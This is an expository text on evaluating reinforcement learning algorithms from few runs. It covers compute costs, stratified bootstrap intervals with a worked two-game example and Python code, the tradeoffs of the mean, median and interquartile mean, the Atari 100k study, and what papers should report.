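On a large benchmark, even five runs per task can cost more than a research group can pay. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, worked out what it took to test Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. One run on one Atari game took about five days on a P100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Five runs on each of 57 games therefore took

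57 × 5 × 5 days = 1,425 GPU-days

or 34,200 hours, not counting the runs spent on tuning. Agarwal and colleagues took their figure of over 1,000 days from this estimate. A single P100 cost about $6,000, roughly 20 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America.

Comparing several methods multiplies the compute required. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) compared three conditions on 57 games with three runs each, and gives the total as up to 49,248 GPU-hours, or about 2,050 days on one GPU. Each run also used 100 CPUs to play the game.

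Runs have since become much faster. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes BTR, an algorithm meant for desktop computers, which finishes a standard Atari run in 11.5 hours on a fast desktop and 52 hours on an older one. In *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies run in parallel on one GPU. PPO then trains for 100 million steps in under an hour from images, and in under 17 minutes when it receives object positions directly. *Assistax* (2025), a simulator for robots that assist people, cut a typical run from about 8.3 hours to 20 minutes.

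| Algorithm and task | Hardware | One run | 20 runs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, Atari game | P100 GPU | 5 days | 100 days |
| BTR, Atari game | desktop with an RTX 4090 | 11.5 hours | 9.6 days |
| PPO, JAXtari game, from images | A100 GPU | under 1 hour | under 20 hours |
| PPO, JAXtari game, from object positions | A100 GPU | under 17 minutes | under 6 hours |

The rows differ in algorithm, hardware and length of training, so they only give a rough idea of the trend.

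Some researchers have used the compute they saved to do more runs. *MinAtar* (2019), a set of five miniature Atari-like games that run on an ordinary processor, reported results from 30 runs per agent and game, and *Assistax* used 16. But Delfosse and colleagues used three runs unless they stated otherwise. At under an hour per run, 20 runs on each of their 15 main games would take less than 300 GPU-hours, or about 12 days on one GPU. With a simulator this fast, doing three runs per game is a decision about how to use the compute budget, and a reader can reasonably ask for more. Many tasks have no such simulator, though, and experimenters working on them have to learn as much as possible from three or five runs.

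### Combining runs from many tasks

Three runs on one task say very little, but three runs on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k give 78 scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using all of them to estimate one number for the whole suite, with an interval from the stratified bootstrap. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the scores from all tasks on a common scale. On Atari, 0 usually stands for an agent that acts at random and 1 for an average human player.
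2. For each task separately, draw as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement.
3. Put the drawn scores from all tasks together and compute one statistic, such as their mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Suppose an experimenter trains an algorithm three times on each of two games. On game A, a random agent scores 100 and a human scores 1,100. On game B, the random agent scores 0 and the human scores 50. Each run's normalised score is the trained agent's score minus the random agent's, divided by the human's score minus the random agent's.

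| Game | Scores | Normalised scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300, 500, 1,000 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.2 |

The overall mean is 0.85. One resample might contain 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 from game A and 1.4, 1.0 and 1.4 from game B, with a mean of 0.8. Each game has 27 possible ordered draws, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 resamples, and listing them all gives an exact interval of 0.67 to 1.05.

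For game A alone, the percentile interval from three runs would be the range of the scores, 0.2 to 0.9. With two games, the lowest possible mean, 0.6, requires drawing the worst run three times on both games, which happens in only one resample out of 729. The interval's lower end is therefore above 0.6. Each additional task makes such extreme resamples rarer.

Drawing within each task matters because a repeated experiment would again have three runs of each game. If the experimenter pooled all six scores, some resamples would contain five scores from the easy game and one from the hard one. The interval would widen to roughly 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the extra width would come from the difference between the games, which is not random.

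In Python, with one row of normalised scores per task:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import trim_mean

scores = ((0.2, 0.4, 0.9), (1.0, 1.2, 1.4))
rng = np.random.default_rng(seed=0)
B = 50000

draws = tuple(rng.choice(row, size=(B, len(row))) for row in scores)
resamples = np.hstack(draws)

print(np.percentile(resamples.mean(axis=1), (2.5, 97.5)))
print(np.percentile(trim_mean(resamples, 0.25, axis=1), (2.5, 97.5)))
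```

### The interquartile mean

The last line of the code replaces the mean with the interquartile mean, or IQM, which sorts the scores from all the tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A quarter of six scores is 1.5, which the function rounds down to one. It therefore drops 0.2 and 1.4 and averages the other four scores to get 0.875. The interval is 0.65 to 1.10, slightly wider than the one for the mean. Trimming discards information, and this example has no extreme scores to make that worthwhile.

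Some Atari games allow an agent to score many times what a human does. Agarwal and colleagues found two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one game out of 55 adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing at human level on every game. Papers therefore often reported the median instead, averaging the runs on each game and taking the middle one of these averages.

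The median has a different weakness. With 26 games, it is the average of the two games in the middle, so the other 24 matter only through their position in the order. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. It also wastes most of the runs. Suppose the games differ so much in difficulty that chance never changes their order, and that scores on every game have the same standard deviation s between runs. With N runs per game, the standard errors are

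- median (2 games): s/√(2N)
- IQM (about 13 games): s/√(13N)
- mean (26 games): s/√(26N)

The median's interval is then about 2.5 times as wide as the IQM's, because the IQM averages half of all the scores. The same reason applies in practice, but the ratio varies because the games' averages lie closer together and their spreads differ.

The median is also biased when there are few runs, because chance affects which games fall in the middle. For SPR, one of the algorithms in the Atari 100k study, the expected median from three runs differed by 0.05 from the median from 100 runs. For the IQM, the difference was 0.006.

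*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* reports all three statistics for the same set of runs, with three runs on each of 56 Atari games. Its method, RL-D², chooses several actions at a time, as do the "Macro" versions of the older algorithms DQN and IMPALA. The table gives normalised scores with 95 percent stratified bootstrap intervals.

| Algorithm | Mean | Median | IQM |
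|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9.49 (9.31 to 9.68) | 1.77 (1.76 to 1.81) | 1.89 (1.88 to 1.90) |
| DQN-Macro | 7.54 (6.38 to 9.46) | 1.51 (1.44 to 1.57) | 1.91 (1.88 to 1.94) |
| IMPALA | 16.55 (16.07 to 17.07) | 2.33 (2.30 to 2.37) | 3.17 (3.08 to 3.23) |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 (17.88 to 18.15) | 2.36 (2.22 to 2.45) | 2.69 (2.66 to 2.71) |
| RL-D² | 31.33 (29.74 to 33.00) | 4.09 (4.00 to 4.20) | 4.98 (4.96 to 5.00) |

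For DQN-Macro, the width of the interval for the mean is 41 percent of the mean, while the width of the interval for the IQM is only 3 percent of the IQM. A few games with huge and variable scores probably account for the difference.

The choice of statistic can change the ranking. IMPALA-Macro scores higher than IMPALA by mean, lower by IQM and about the same by median. More runs would not resolve this disagreement, because the three statistics measure different things. An experimenter should choose one before seeing the results and report the others beside it.

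These intervals come from three runs per game, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. This matters for small gaps, such as the 0.02 between DQN and DQN-Macro, but hardly for RL-D², whose IQM is 1.81 above the next best, more than ten times the width of either interval.

### The Atari 100k study

To find out how far results from a few runs can be trusted, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (CURL, DER, DrQ, OTR and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from these and looked at how much the median varied. The study took 18,200 runs, including runs of a second version of DrQ and extra runs of DER. Each run took three to five hours, for a total of roughly 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days.

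The medians varied so much that several published values were far above or below what the same algorithm would typically get. For example, OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assume are enough.

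They also measured how many runs it takes to detect an improvement of known size, using a variant of the lift test that Henderson and colleagues used. They compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25 percent gain and 100 to detect a 10 percent gain. When they didn't raise the scores, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by as much as 20 percent. They needed fewer runs to detect a given improvement with the IQM.

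Twenty-five runs on each of 26 games is 650 runs per algorithm, or about 80 to 135 GPU-days. Atari 100k requires little compute by Atari standards, and 25 percent is a large gain. A reported 10 percent gain in the median from five runs per game is therefore very weak evidence, even though it rests on 130 runs per algorithm.

### What a score for the whole suite leaves out

Pooling tasks narrows an interval partly because the pooled interval estimates a different quantity. In the two-game example, it describes the average over games A and B, and an experimenter who wants to know about game A still has only three runs. RL-D² has by far the highest IQM in the table, but it beat every baseline on only 36 of the 56 games.

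Patterson and colleagues consider fewer runs per environment acceptable as long as the experimenter makes no claims about any single environment. They compared five algorithms on six small environments with ten runs each. The intervals in separate environments overlapped too much to rank the algorithms, but pooling the 60 runs gave a clearer order. They also suggest plotting performance only for the whole collection, which goes too far for a paper with few runs. Plotting the individual scores doesn't amount to a claim about any one task, and it lets readers see whether one environment produced the whole result.

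The pooled number also depends on how the task scores are scaled and weighted. On Procgen, dividing each score by PPO's produces a few very large values that dominate the mean, so Agarwal and colleagues prefer a scale based on the lowest and highest possible scores. Weighting every task equally is also a choice, and Jordan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it led to misleading claims of superhuman performance on Atari.

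The interval also doesn't cover tasks outside the suite, because resampling runs within each task treats the list of tasks as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues offer a variant that resamples the tasks as well, to estimate how the result would change with a different set of games. In the two-game example, a quarter of the resamples would then contain only game A and another quarter only game B, and the interval would widen from 0.67–1.05 to 0.35–1.30. The variant also produced much wider intervals on Atari. It works with only one or two runs per task, which allowed them to include MuZero, an algorithm with a single published run per game. But it treats the games as a random sample from a larger population, and nobody chose the Atari games that way, so the wider interval is useful as a warning about generalising but is not an accurate forecast for new tasks.

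Trimming can also hide occasional failures. Suppose two algorithms each have ten runs on 26 games. One scores 1.0 on every run, so its mean is 1.0. The other scores 1.0 on nine of its ten runs on each game, but the remaining run fails completely and scores 0, so its mean is 0.9. The IQM drops the lowest 65 of each algorithm's 260 scores, including all 26 failures, so both algorithms get an IQM of exactly 1.0, and the bootstrap interval for the unreliable one would have no width.

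For this reason, Jordan and colleagues use the mean, and argue that anyone looking for an algorithm that works reliably on every problem needs a statistic that includes the worst scores. Patterson and colleagues warn against trimming on a single task, but defend the IQM for large collections such as Atari, which was its original purpose. Scores on games that almost every agent masters, such as Pong, or where almost none makes progress, such as Montezuma's Revenge, do little to show which algorithm is better and can distort the average.

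The other reply is that Agarwal and colleagues never meant the IQM to stand alone. They suggest several additions that keep the low scores:

- The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1.0. Scores above the target count as no shortfall. For the two algorithms above, it is 0 and 0.1.
- The mean of the lowest quarter of scores would be 1.0 and 0.6.
- A performance profile plots, for every possible threshold, the share of runs that score above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the two curves would stand at 100 and 90 percent.

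Profiles can also show where a ranking changes, which a single average would hide. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN, another successor to DQN, had more runs than Rainbow above every threshold of 2 or higher, but fewer above lower thresholds.

These additions answer most of the objection, but they don't reveal when a run fails on an easy game. On a real suite, the lowest quarter of scores comes mainly from the hardest games, and in the pooled results such a failure looks the same as an ordinary run on a hard game. Readers need the scores for each task to find these failures.

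### Asking a question that fewer runs can answer

Patterson and colleagues reject the argument that limited computing power justifies too few runs. They write that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research, and that a group without enough computing power for a proper Atari experiment should likewise run a different experiment that its resources allow.

Smaller tasks allow more runs on the same computing budget. Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow study on four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole, with 100 runs per result. The slowest took under two hours per run on an ordinary processor, so 100 runs on all four took less than 800 processor-hours for each version of the algorithm. They also used the MinAtar games, with ten runs. As in the original study, combining all of Rainbow's components worked best overall. But one component, which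 makes the agent predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average, sometimes hurt performance when it was the only one added to DQN. The original study, on Atari games, had not concluded this. A result on small tasks is therefore a good reason to expect something similar on large ones, but it doesn't replace testing on them.

Jordan and colleagues propose a larger change, in which researchers put more effort into "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments that vary one thing to find out how an algorithm works. They borrow the term from Hooker, who criticised competitive benchmarking in another field in 1995. Ranking algorithms on benchmarks takes many runs when their performance is close, and the ranking doesn't show why one did better. In a survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, Jordan and colleagues found benchmark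 comparisons in 131 (91 percent) and scientific tests in 51 (35 percent).

Their own example concerns exploration. Some methods pay the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried:

bonus = β/√(number of times the agent has taken this action in this situation)

Here β sets the size of the bonus. Other methods start episodes in places the agent has seldom visited. Jordan and colleagues asked whether each method improves the agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it often visits, whereas a benchmark would compare the returns of the two approaches.

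The paper used a small grid of four connected rooms with two goals, one worth 5 points and 10 steps from the start, the other worth 10 points and 17 steps away. The grid was small enough to calculate the best achievable value of every position and measure how far each agent's behaviour fell short of it. Over 100 runs per method, the exploration methods improved behaviour over a larger part of the grid, especially those that changed the starting position. Those methods did about as well as starting each episode at a random position, which suggests that their benefit came from the choice of starting positions. None of the methods came close to the best values. The paper suggests that this may be because the learning rate never decreases, but leaves that explanation for others to test.

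The proposal still requires runs. This experiment used 100 per method, which was feasible only because the grid was tiny, and Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that controlled experiments aren't always easier to analyse. The advantage is that the experimenter can fit the question to the available compute. If only one long run is possible, they suggest saving the agent partway through, training it briefly with one exploration method, measuring the change, then restoring the saved copy and trying another method. This compares the methods within one agent's training, but it can't show whether a different agent would respond the same way.

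They would keep benchmarks, but with weaker claims, to check that an idea still works outside controlled conditions. That seems the right role for a benchmark with three runs per task. However, someone choosing an algorithm for a particular job still needs a performance comparison, which an explanation of how the algorithms work cannot fully replace.

### What to report from three to five runs

A paper with three to five runs per task can still be useful if it gives readers what they need to judge the results:

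- every run's score, by task, including runs that diverged or learned nothing
- the number of runs, and whether the experimenter fixed it in advance
- how each run became a score, for example the mean return over the last 100 episodes
- the type of interval, its confidence level, the number of resamples, and whether the resampling covered runs, episodes or tasks
- for a suite, the reference scores used for normalising and the statistic chosen to summarise it
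- how many settings and comparisons the experimenter tried

The individual scores are the most important thing to report, because readers can compute any summary from them. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined results on the DeepMind Control Suite, they computed stratified bootstrap intervals for the algorithms whose authors had supplied individual runs, but had to use a different kind of interval for CURL, SUNRISE and one other algorithm. They published all their own runs.

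For the five scores used earlier, a complete statement could be as short as this:

> Five runs scored 1,200, 2,900, 3,100, 3,300 and 3,500. The mean is 2,800, with a 95 percent Student's t interval of 1,655 to 3,945. One run mostly failed, and five runs are too few to estimate how often runs fail this way.

After one failure in five runs, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate extends from 0.5 to 72 percent.

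Comparisons need the same care. The Walker2d results show only that ACKTR had a higher average than DDPG in these runs, and either algorithm could be better.

With three runs on a single task, printing the three scores is clearer than printing their percentile interval. It is also clearer to describe the scores as examples of what the algorithm can do, as Jordan and colleagues recommend for benchmark results from small samples.
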